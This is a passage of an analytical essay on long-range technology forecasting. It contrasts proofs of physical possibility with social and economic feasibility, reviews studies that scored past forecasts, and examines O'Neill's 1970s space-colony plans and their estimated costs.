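# Physical possibility and social feasibility in long-range technology forecasts

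## What a proof of physical possibility tells a forecaster

In a talk that Caltech published around 1970, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke forecast that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, camera, keyboard and microphone, through which anyone could exchange pictures and text with anyone else. Physics allowed such machines, and people eventually bought them in enormous numbers, but in 1980 hardly any home had one. How much does a forecaster learn from knowing that physics permits a technology?

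Long-range technology forecasts reach decades ahead, too far to extrapolate from products already on sale. Many rest on a physical feasibility argument: known physical law allows the technology and engineers can analyse a design for it, so it will exist. People have argued this way about space colonies, fusion power and molecular machinery, and now do so about artificial intelligence. But a forecast that gives a date also needs to address social feasibility, which this argument leaves out. Social feasibility is whether people, firms and governments would pay for the technology, permit it and keep using it within a given time.

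### Five rungs and three kinds of constraint

It helps to picture a technology climbing a ladder.

1. Allowed by physics: known law does not forbid it, and someone can describe a design that should work.
2. Demonstrated: one specimen works, at whatever cost.
3. Affordable: buyers, investors or a government can cover the cost, and no cheaper rival does the same job.
4. Permitted and wanted: the authorities and the neighbours let it run, and enough people choose it.
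5. In common use.

Demonstration is the second rung and adoption is the fifth, but forecasts often go straight from one to the other. In 1970 Clarke's console was at about the second rung. Television cameras, keyboards and telephone lines all worked, but a computer cost far more than a household could pay. Technologies don't always pass the rungs in order, since a regulator may approve a machine before anyone can afford it, but a technology in common use has normally passed all four lower rungs.

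Economic constraints come from cost, demand, finance or a cheaper alternative. Any competent builder can lay heating cables under a driveway to melt the snow, but most people buy a shovel because it is cheaper. Institutional constraints come from law, licensing, politics, organisations or public consent. For example, a family that has the money and a builder to add a storey to their house still can't add it if the planning office refuses permission.

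Evolutionary constraints are harder to see because they concern the route to the final state. A technology, firm or policy must survive competition at every intermediate step, however good the final state would be. A new messaging app might suit everybody better once everybody had switched, but the first person to install it has nobody to write to. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, described the industrial version with a phrase he connected with Tim May, a "product desert" between present tools and a distant technology, where there is little to sell. The lack of paying customers at any one point is an economic problem, but over the whole route it is an evolutionary one, because a firm that would have prospered once the technology was finished goes bankrupt before then.

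### Exploratory engineering

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularized the word "nanotechnology", has made the most careful version of the physical feasibility argument. His method, which he calls exploratory engineering or sometimes theoretical applied science, is to analyze designs that physics allows but that present tools cannot build. Unlike ordinary design work, which ends in a product, this analysis ends in knowledge of what some future factory could produce.

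Szabo, who defends the method, admits only mature and well-tested physics. He rules out wormholes, because the theory behind them is too new, and dramatic breakthroughs in weather forecasting, because they would need science nobody has yet done. The designs are simple and have wide safety margins. Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, which reprints passages from Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, gives Drexler's reason for thinking this is enough. A scientist wants the one correct theory, which a single failed prediction can refute, whereas an engineer wants any design that works, leaves room for error, and can ignore a hundred failed versions once one succeeds. An engineer may therefore be able to design around gaps in knowledge that would stop a scientist.

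Drexler often returns to the precedent of spaceflight. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he says that nobody in the early twentieth century could build large aerospace vehicles, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

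A short calculation shows where the confidence came from. The rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, is

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after the burn. Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, counting losses to gravity and air. Kerosene burning in liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3. A single-stage rocket must then weigh about 23 times as much at lift-off as it does with dry tanks, which leaves some 4 per cent of the weight for tanks, engines and cargo together. If two stages share the work equally, each needs a ratio of only 4.8, and some 21 per cent is left at each stage for its own hardware and everything it carries. Suppose an engineer guesses that tanks and engines will take up 10 per cent of the weight.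 The single stage fails. The two-stage rocket works, and it still works, with less cargo, if the guess was too low by half. The margin absorbs the engineer's ignorance.

A proof of physical possibility sets a lower bound on what technology can do. A 1995 paper reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) illustrates this with the strength of materials. Diamond exists, so the greatest possible tensile strength is at least that of diamond. Quantum mechanics gives upper bounds, though the easiest to derive are far above the true limit. The paper proposes sorting technologies into three groups: those that are physically feasible, those that are physically infeasible, and those whose feasibility nobody has determined or perhaps can determine. Many arguments about the future would improve if the participants first agreed on which group a proposal belongs to.

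In the same paper, Drexler says plainly that the bins leave out how technology will develop in the marketplace. To foresee that, one would have to predict "the detailed course of human events", and he presumes that nobody can. Physical possibilities have "nothing to do with time or prediction", he writes, except in the trivial sense that whatever lies beyond present technology can only arrive later. He allows that if past trends continue, a forecast that people will reach the known possibilities "may perhaps have some plausibility". He thinks one can know something about where the technology race ends without knowing its course or pace.

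Drexler has only sometimes kept the question of whether a technology is physically possible separate from the question of when it will arrive. The Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014) reports that he warned policy-makers at Oxford in January 2014 that "the time required to get from here to these technologies is unknown". The economist Robin Hanson, who accepts the physics, complains in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias that much of *Radical Abundance* seems to assume a sudden and perhaps early arrival without really arguing for it.

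How to develop the technology gets more attention, though much less than the technology itself. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler spent fourteen chapters on principles, components and complete systems and two on how to get there, and the section on development time was headed "some considerations". He did not think development was mainly a technical matter, and wrote in 2013 that its greatest challenges were "institutional and informational".

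Exploratory engineers estimate what a finished system would cost to run. In the 2006 edition, for example, Drexler expects raw materials to be the main cost of production. But engineers cannot derive the cost of developing the system from physics. That cost includes failed prototypes, wages, and interest on decades of borrowing. To fill this gap, Szabo proposed "exploratory business plans", which add cost projections and cash-flow spreadsheets to the physical designs. He drafted one for mining gold on Mars. When people wished him luck in finding investors, he replied that they had missed the point, which was to learn which areas of future technology could cover their costs.

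Writers tend to be less careful about separating what is possible from when it will happen once the calculation is over. In the preface to that 2006 edition, Drexler writes that abilities of this magnitude "may arrive sooner than most would expect", and in an endorsement at the front, the inventor Ray Kurzweil sees a clear roadmap to their full realisation "over the next couple of decades". Neither remark follows from the analysis. Both rest on a judgement about the pace of research, which may be sound or unsound but gains some authority from appearing beside the physics.

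### The completion conjecture

A forecaster might still feel that whatever physics allows must turn up eventually. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states a version of this idea, which he calls the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that neglect only delays a capability. Even if nobody funds the direct route to it, general progress in instruments and understanding will one day make that route so easy that a tiny effort is enough, or will open another route.

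Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would never achieve it. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that provides the capability but never do so, even though research continues in other areas. The second possibility is a failure of social feasibility, and it should worry a forecaster more because no calculation about the device can rule it out.

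Even if the conjecture is true, it is less useful to a forecaster than it seems. It specifies no date beyond "the long run", so a capability that arrives in the year 4000 satisfies it as well as one that arrives in 2040. It also concerns capabilities, whereas most forecasts concern particular machines. If people obtain abundant clean electricity from one source, that satisfies the conjecture on that point even if no other source is ever developed. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, so the conjecture reaches only the second rung of the ladder.

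He argues, rightly, that the far future is not always harder to predict than the near future. We may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, yet know that in five hours she will be at her destination. But the example works because we already know that she wants to get there and roughly how long the journey takes. With a technology that nobody has built, people disagree about whether anyone will want to build it and how long that would take.

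### Clarke's two failures

Clarke still makes the best case for trusting physics over the doubters. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a chapter of which appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), he sorted the mistakes of past sceptics into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they lead to. His example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when George Cayley, Octave Chanute and others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons well from the known facts but overlooks the chance that the decisive ones are still undiscovered.

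This warning is hard to fault when applied to physical possibility. An eminent person's sense that something is absurd is poor evidence against a sound calculation, and people have often called things impossible because they could not see how to do them. Exploratory engineering counters such failures of nerve by requiring sceptics to identify the error in the calculation.

Clarke's 1970 talk also attributes a different kind of mistake to failure of imagination. The chief engineer of the British post office, asked whether the telephone had any use in England, answered that the country had plenty of messenger boys. Critics of the first motor cars observed that there were no roads outside the cities. A committee rejected Gutenberg's press because hardly anybody could read, though Clarke admits that this story may be apocryphal. None of these people doubted that the machine worked. They objected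 that it had a cheap rival, lacked infrastructure or lacked customers. These obstacles were real, but the critics wrongly assumed that they would last. For a forecaster, the stories show that social constraints can give way and that the speed at which they do so matters a great deal. Clarke says the roads came "within a lifetime", which is quick for a civilisation but far too slow for an investor who had counted on ten years.

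Clarke's choice of cases is also a problem, because he collected only sceptics who were wrong. Sceptics who were right about a flying car or a food pill don't become anecdotes, so his list cannot show how often doubt is mistaken. Some of his own forecasts in the same talk would have proved sceptics right. He told his audience that within a couple of decades families would buy a kitchen automat that stored a month of dehydrated meals and cooked whichever one they dialled. He also said that ultra-intelligent machines were certain to come but that "nobody knows when", and almost at once added that they would probably arrive by 2001. The first statement is a claim about possibility and the second is a forecast. He may have thought they meant the same thing, and he offered no argument for getting from one to the other.

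### The arithmetic of a dated forecast

Elementary probability shows how large that step is. Fix a year T. Let A mean that physics allows the technology, D that someone has demonstrated it by T, C that it has become affordable by T, W that it has become permitted and wanted by T, and U that it is in common use by T. Then

P(U) = P(A) × P(D | A) × P(C | A, D) × P(W | A, D, C) × P(U | A, D, C, W)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the probability of a demonstration by year T given that physics allows one. The product on the right is the probability that all five statements hold, which equals P(U) because common use, as defined here, requires the other four.

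The first factor, physical possibility, is the only one that does not depend on the date T. Suppose physics certainly allows a technology and, to use invented numbers, each of the other four factors is 0.7 for a date twenty years away. The probability of common use is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. For a date a century away, the four factors might each be 0.95, which would raise the probability to 81 per cent with no change in the physics.

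The formula also shows how much a proof of feasibility should change a forecast. Since no factor can exceed one, P(U) can never be larger than P(A), so the forecast for a perpetual-motion machine is zero however many people want one. A proof that the thing is possible raises P(A) to one. If the other factors stay the same, this divides the forecast by the previous value of P(A). Somebody in Newcomb's position, who gave flight a 5 per cent chance of being possible, should raise the forecast twentyfold on seeing a sound design. Somebody who was already 90 per cent sure should raise it by about a ninth, from 22 per cent to 24 in the twenty-year example. Most people who argue about long-range technology today are much closer to the second position, so further proofs of possibility will hardly change their forecasts.

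Bostrom's conjecture implies that the second factor approaches one as T moves further into the future, provided that research continues and no other technology delivers the capability first. It does not specify how fast this happens or cover the last three factors.

Each of those factors has to be conditional, estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded, and people who multiply long chains of guesses often get this wrong. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in his foreword to Drexler's book, compared looking far ahead to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning", and he wanted several independent supports under each storey before anyone added the next. He also remarked that the most successful forecasters had been novelists, Clarke among them, perhaps because they cared as much about the pressures and choices inside their imagined societies as about the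 machines. Evidence for the last three factors has to come from such pressures and choices in the past: what earlier technologies cost at each stage, who licensed them or refused to, and how many people kept buying them.

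## How often long-range technology forecasts came true

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, a book of long-range forecasts. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Because the list has a fixed length and a deadline, later readers could count how many of its forecasts came true.

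Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, recruited eight judges from industry and universities to grade technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports that each judge worked alone and graded every innovation from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent met that standard. The judges gave their best grades to cheap high-capacity communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence.

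Whether 45 per cent is a good score depends partly on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it a great likelihood of success before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser considers whether a great likelihood meant only 65 to 90 per cent, but thinks the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, is evidence against this. Kahn and Wiener said they would accept even-money bets on those, "give or take a factor of five". Such odds correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so each of the hundred "very likely" innovations should have had a probability above 83 per cent. On that reading they expected more than 83 successes and got about 45. A list headed "very likely" is hard to read as anything but predictions, although Kahn and Wiener said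 they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### What counts as coming true

In other studies, long-range hit rates run from 14 to 76 per cent. Some of that spread comes from what the scorers accept as a hit. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, uses flying cars as an example. Engineers had built some by 2010, so a forecast that flying cars would exist by then was right, but a forecast of widespread adoption was wrong.

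The highest rate comes from a study that deliberately counted demonstration as success. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, drawn from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 separate judgements and could give partial credit. A forecast earned full marks if anyone in a technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it to use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

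Kott and Perconti had good reason not to score forecasts by adoption. Armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon in quantity, and a technology forecaster shouldn't have to predict wars. They recommend the same rule to others because scoring by adoption "unduly conflates technology maturity with market and competitive conditions". But those conditions are a large part of social feasibility, so the figure of 0.76 is weak evidence of how many of the technologies came into common use. The military setting probably also raised the figure. A large weapons programme commonly takes about two decades, so a writer in 1996 could find some of the weapons of 2020 among projects that a government was already funding. The list even contains opposing forecasts, such as one that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no ground or air platform would have one.

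Forecasts of adoption can also be accurate over shorter periods. Kott and Perconti mention the TechCast project, which forecasts when a technology will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. When looking ten years ahead, its forecasts have been off by an average of three years in one direction and one year in the other.

Mullins studied a broader set of forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, mostly government and United Nations reports from the 1960s to the 1990s. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of them, all with horizons of at least ten years, and could determine the outcomes of 435. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, one forecast from 1972 was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000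 and passed 380 around 2005. The 28-year horizon allows an error of a little over eight years, so the forecast was successful under this rule.

By this measure, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded, as did 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37 per cent). Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten, but they were also allowed a wider window. The rule also counts a forecast as a failure if the event happened too early. In 1964 an expert panel predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942. Mullins set aside twelve extreme errors like that one. Of the remaining 423 forecasts, 236 (56 per cent) described something that happened at some date, and 36 per cent described something that happened within the window.

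### Computers, trends and panels of experts

The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend more on its subject than on how far ahead it looks. Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while no other field exceeded 50 per cent. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap thirty years later. Forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare had an average accuracy score of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

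Albright suggests that by 1967 computers and communications had been growing more capable and less expensive for long enough that a forecaster could extend the trends. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which sustains the trends. This explanation is plausible, but a panel's grades cannot confirm it. Solar power and computer chips provide a harder test. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap they found "far from obvious".

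Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those based on expert opinion succeeded 16 per cent of the time. The gap may not be due to the methods alone, because they were applied to different subjects. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study at RAND, the American research institute, in which 11 of 61 succeeded. The trend forecasts came from three documents with very different records: 19 of 28 for NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 17 of 40 for a United Nations study of urban and rural population, and 2 of 10 for a United Nations report on agriculture. The RAND panel made forecasts about immunisation and robots, whereas the population study projected the growth of cities, which should be easier by any method.

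The choice of documents may also explain the lowest rate, which comes from an earlier study that Kott and Perconti cite. Mullins and three colleagues applied the same 30 per cent rule to technology forecasts and found that 14 per cent of those with horizons of eleven years or more succeeded. In the later study, for which Open Philanthropy had picked documents partly for their analytical rigour, 37 per cent of the technology forecasts succeeded.

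### "Fine" or poor?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes the method. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. The scorers also rated how far each prediction departed from expectations at the time, and separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or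 culture.

The table gives the results for predictions at least thirty years out, excluding ambiguous ones. The third column of figures is the first minus the second.

| | All predictions | What technology could do | Technology with economy or culture | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
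| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive, Heinlein "pretty unserious" and Clarke in between, and he calls the overall record "fine". *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), the report he is discussing, reaches a similar verdict, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky argues that since people who were mostly guessing off the cuff still got nearly half of their predictions right, one shouldn't dismiss more careful long-range forecasts, including those about AI, merely because they are long-range.

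The case for calling the record "poor" rests on judging famous futurists' predictions strictly. An admirer of the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions had come true and pointed to a list on Wikipedia. Only 4 of the 59 ratable predictions on that list, or 7 per cent, happened as written and on time. By the same standard, the physicist Michio Kaku scores about 3 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. A strict reader would also object that Arb passed some sentences that say only that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could refute, and that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses that such a reader would count as misses.

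To test the second complaint, we can count every ambiguous or near-miss prediction as wrong. The three writers' combined rate then falls from 44 per cent to 37, which is still far above 7 per cent. Easy predictions don't explain the gap either, since the writers got 25 of the 62 difficult ones right (40 per cent), although the scorers judged difficulty in hindsight. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from which forecasters were scored. Kurzweil assumed that exponential growth would continue in almost everything, and he also did poorly with more lenient graders. Karnofsky reports that volunteers who scored Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 marked 52 per cent flatly false.

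"Fine" therefore seems right as an answer to people who think the distant future can't be predicted at all. Thoughtful amateurs can predict non-obvious developments decades ahead and be right perhaps two times in five. But "fine" is too generous for anyone who has to plan around a date, because most of these predictions didn't give one. The strict scores also have weaknesses, chiefly that they rest on one reader's judgement and, for some authors, on only part of a book.

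Some disagreements about whether a prediction came true depend on whether it is read as a claim about physical possibility or social feasibility. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this incorrect, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay called that ruling debatable. Heinlein was right if space travel means that somebody goes to space, since Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, but wrong if it means that ordinary people buy tickets.

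### What the scores cannot show

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from this literature. He gives seven reasons, the first of which is vague wording. The RAND panel predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. It also predicted a central data store with "wide access", which could mean thousands of users or billions, so the prediction might have come true in any of several decades. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. In 1980, one forecaster predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources did not give figures for that exact year, and such figures would still not have settled where a city ends.

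Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 per cent confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90. Few had much reason to be careful, because hardly anyone planned to check the results. No study assigned methods to forecasters at random, so nobody can say whether extending a trend made forecasts more accurate or whether people extend trends mainly where forecasting is easy. Muehlhauser adds that the old accuracy rates may not apply today, because forecasters may have changed since the 1960s. Some, for instance, have trained themselves to state accurate probabilities.

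His remaining reason, the lack of a baseline, casts the most doubt on the percentages. A forecaster can reach 100 per cent by predicting only the obvious. It would help to know what an ordinary educated person would have said in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, but nobody asked. Mullins tried to fill the gap by calculating how often a random guess would succeed. He picked a forecast horizon at random between 1 and 36 years, assumed the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, and found that the guess fell inside the 30 per cent window 21 per cent of the time. Muehlhauser does not find this convincing, because it assumes that the event will happen within the 59 years, which is often what is in doubt. Mullins then concluded that every method beat a guess, including expert opinion, which scored 17 per cent after the removal of outliers. But his statistical test checked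 only whether a method was clearly worse than 21 per cent, so passing it does not show that a method was better than a guess.

None of these studies isolates forecasts based on physics alone. Mullins sorted forecasts into seven methods, such as trend analysis, models and expert opinion, but none of the seven was an engineering analysis of what physical law allows. Albright's judges graded a list of innovations, not the reasons for expecting them. So nobody knows how often forecasts based on physics alone come true, and a figure such as 45 per cent is at most a starting point for an estimate.

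Arb's figures come closest to testing whether physical possibility is easier to foresee than social feasibility. All three writers did better at predicting what technology could do (51 per cent combined) than how it would interact with the economy or culture (35 per cent). The gap suggests that it is, but Arb sorted the predictions by subject, not by the reasoning behind them, and the capability group includes some that any physicist would have found easy, such as Heinlein's that there would be no time travel.

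### Why some of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts failed

A percentage also doesn't show why a forecast missed. The table below sorts twelve innovations from Kahn and Wiener's list that had not arrived by 2000, or not in the form they described. The sorting is only an illustration. It doesn't come from any of the scoring studies, and another person might well classify an item or two differently.

| Innovation on the 1967 list | The position by 2000 |
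|---|---|
| **Science or engineering not achieved** | |
| Human hibernation for hours or days | Surgeons cooled some patients during operations, but nobody could make a person hibernate |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Nobody had come close |
| Some control of weather or climate | Pilots seeded clouds, with disputed results |
| Inexpensive, reasonably effective missile defence | The United States opened one costly system in 1975 and closed it within months |
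| Programmed dreams | Nobody had a reliable method |
| **Possible but not bought** | |
| Artificial moons to light large areas at night | A Russian spacecraft unfolded a 20-metre mirror in 1993 and swept a faint spot of sunlight across Europe; street lamps were cheaper |
| Undersea colonies | Divers lived in seabed habitats for weeks in the 1960s, but few people had a reason to stay |
| Automated grocery stores | A grocer opened one in Memphis in 1937; shops and customers kept to self-service |
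| Individual flying platforms | American test pilots flew one in 1955, and the armed forces did not order it in quantity |
| A permanent base on the Moon | Astronauts landed six times between 1969 and 1972, and no government paid for a base |
| Mining the deep ocean floor | A consortium raised metal-bearing nodules from the Pacific in 1978, but mines on land were cheaper |
| **Possible but not permitted** | |
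| Excavation with nuclear explosives | A 1962 test in Nevada dug a crater about 100 metres deep; fallout, public opposition and the 1963 test-ban treaty stood in the way of using the method |

In seven of the twelve cases, someone had already shown that the technology, or the hardest part of it, could work. An argument that any of those seven was physically feasible would have been sound, but the forecast would still have failed. The twelve cases are hand-picked, so the proportions can't be generalized to other forecasts.

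The boundaries between the groups are also unclear. Ocean mining faced both an economic constraint, the price of metals, and an institutional one, a long dispute over who owned the seabed. Missile defence may belong in the second group, since a richer or more frightened country might have accepted a system that was effective but expensive. Only one item clearly falls under permission, perhaps because regulators seldom need to forbid something that hardly anyone is trying to sell.

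### Experts who said it could not be done

No comparable hit rate exists for pessimists. Mullins's data contain no forecasts that something would not happen by a given date. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived although no one in their sample had predicted them, and they consider this omission a more serious limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts. The evidence that experts are too quick to call things impossible therefore consists mostly of anecdotes like those Clarke collected, and people disagree about how many of those are valid.

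Some well-known stories about failed forecasts are true. In 1920 the *New York Times* claimed in an editorial that a rocket could not work in a vacuum, and mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking it could. The editorial contradicted physics that was already more than two centuries old. The paper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. Other stories are probably made up. Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office, supposedly said in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented, but nobody has found a record of it.

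In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from the atom as "moonshine". Nine years later a reactor was running in Chicago. He hadn't misread the facts available to him, since the collisions he was studying took in far more energy than they gave out, and nobody discovered fission until December 1938. Some historians also doubt that he meant it, because he had privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

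Many of the popular examples don't involve claims of impossibility. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* describes a collection of examples by Nathan Rosenberg, an economist of technology at Stanford. It includes Western Union's refusal to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000, a story that rests largely on the later recollections of Bell's assistant. Even if the story is accurate, the company misjudged a market, and it was in the telephone business itself within about a year. Rosenberg argued that people who saw an invention working often failed to foresee what others would use it for. This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of adoption in either direction, but it is little evidence about whether experts misjudge physics.

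Muehlhauser's *Futurism's Track Record* gives a broader impression, based on his reading of many old predictions and histories of invention. He thinks educated opinion at any given time "almost always massively underestimates" what will become technically feasible. Futurists, in his view, judge feasibility much better if they respect known physics, but they often expect things too soon and, like everyone else, show little ability to foresee social consequences. He says a systematic survey would be better, though expensive.

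Mullins's dates only partly support the impression that long-range forecasters are too optimistic. Among forecasts of events with a known date, the predicted date was too early about as often as it was too late. This comparison leaves out 187 of the 423 forecasts, which had no date of occurrence, and many of those described things that had still not arrived. The expert forecasts, nearly all from the RAND panel, show both errors. Nineteen of the 58 came true, on average about six years sooner than the experts had expected, and the other 39 had no recorded date.

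## Space colonies: the plan of the 1970s and what happened

In 1969 Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, asked the most ambitious students in an introductory course, almost as a joke, whether people could build towns in empty space using only existing materials. The calculations suggested they could, so he kept working on the idea. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) described four sizes of colony and gave an "earliest estimated date" for each, from 1988 for a town of 10,000 people to 2008 for a pair of cylinders 32 kilometres long that might hold up to 20 million. The physics was sound, but nobody has built even the smallest colony.

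A colony would spin, and its residents would feel the push of the floor as weight. To match gravity on Earth, a drum of radius r metres must turn once every

T = 2π√(r/g)

seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The largest colony, with a radius of 3,200 metres, would take 114 seconds. Its steel bands would have to hold in the air and support the soil as well as themselves. Their own weight produces a stress of ρgr, where ρ is the density of steel, or about 245 megapascals. O'Neill allowed a working stress of about 1,030, which he derived from the bridge steels of the 1920s, so the bands' own weight would use up only about a quarter of their strength.

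O'Neill's work was an early example of what Drexler, who worked with O'Neill's group as a student, later named exploratory engineering. O'Neill asked readers to treat his plan for the first colony as an "existence proof of feasibility" that experts in other fields would improve.

### The plan, step by step

O'Neill described the plan in detail in his testimony to Congress, *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth* (O'Neill, 1975), and in an article for *The Futurist* (O'Neill, 1976). The plan had five steps.

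1. The space shuttle, and a freight rocket with the same engines, lift equipment and about 2,000 workers. They set up a construction station at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit equally far from the Earth and the Moon, near which an object can stay indefinitely.
2. Another 200 people open a mine on the Moon and build a mass driver, an electric motor laid out in a straight line several miles long. It accelerates small buckets of soil to escape velocity. The soil flies on into space, and the buckets return for another load.
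3. A collector catches the soil. Workers at L5 use sunlight to turn it into aluminium, glass and oxygen, and in six years they build a colony of 500,000 tons called Island One. About 98 per cent of its mass comes from the Moon.
4. Ten thousand people move in. Four thousand build more colonies and six thousand build solar power satellites, at a rate of two a year.
5. Crews move the satellites to an orbit where each stays above one spot on the Earth. The satellites beam power down as microwaves, and sales of electricity repay the investment.

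In O'Neill's fastest case, each colony could build another in two years. By the thirteenth year, the satellites could supply the whole American market for new generating capacity.

In the summer of 1975, 28 physical and social scientists spent ten weeks studying space colonies at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. NASA published their work as report SP-413, and the National Space Society has republished the chapter on schedules and costs as *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*. The group allowed 22 years: five for research on Earth, three to five for tests in low orbit, five to set up operations on the Moon and at L5, six to build the shell, and four to finish the radiation shield and move people in, with some overlap. They set no start date, but a note to one table uses 1990 as an example, which would put completion in 2012.

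O'Neill was more hopeful. He believed that Island One could be operating "before 1990" if people started at once, "with determination and drive". He put the cost at $100 billion, give or take $50 billion, and called his economic analysis a first approximation. In his book *The High Frontier* (1976), he said he was not making predictions, but he thought there would likely be a community in space within thirty years.

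The date was never strictly wrong, because it assumed an immediate start and nobody started at once. The same defence would excuse almost any forecast, since social feasibility is entirely a question of whether somebody starts. O'Neill did offer evidence that somebody would. He reported that the letters he received were 100 to 1 in favour, and that in a telephone survey by volunteers in Tucson, two-thirds of those who had heard of the project supported it. The chairman of the House subcommittee on space told him "It's something that will happen", and the astronomer Carl Sagan testified that the idea was practical. But people who write to a physicist about space colonies are not a fair sample, and neither they nor the people of Tucson had to pay for the project. The government gave the research about $40,000 in 1975.

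### What the Ames group thought it would cost

The group estimated the total cost at $190.8 billion, nearly five times that of the Apollo Moon landings. (These sums are in 1975 dollars, each worth about six of today's.) Transport accounted for $114.3 billion, all of which depended on the price of reaching low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up. The group assumed $440 a kilogram by shuttle and $200 by a heavy-lift rocket. A spacecraft going beyond low orbit burns propellant that other rockets must first lift there, so each kilogram delivered to L5 required about four in low orbit and cost $800. A kilogram delivered to the Moon required eight and cost $1,600. Once a refinery at L5 was making oxygen from lunar soil, the mass needed in low orbit would fall to about two kilograms for each one delivered to L5 and 3.3 for each one delivered to the Moon.

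The group assumed that developing new hardware would cost $5,000 a kilogram. Costs on earlier space projects had ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 a kilogram, with Apollo at $14,000. At Apollo's rate, most of the $28.5 billion in development costs would have nearly tripled.

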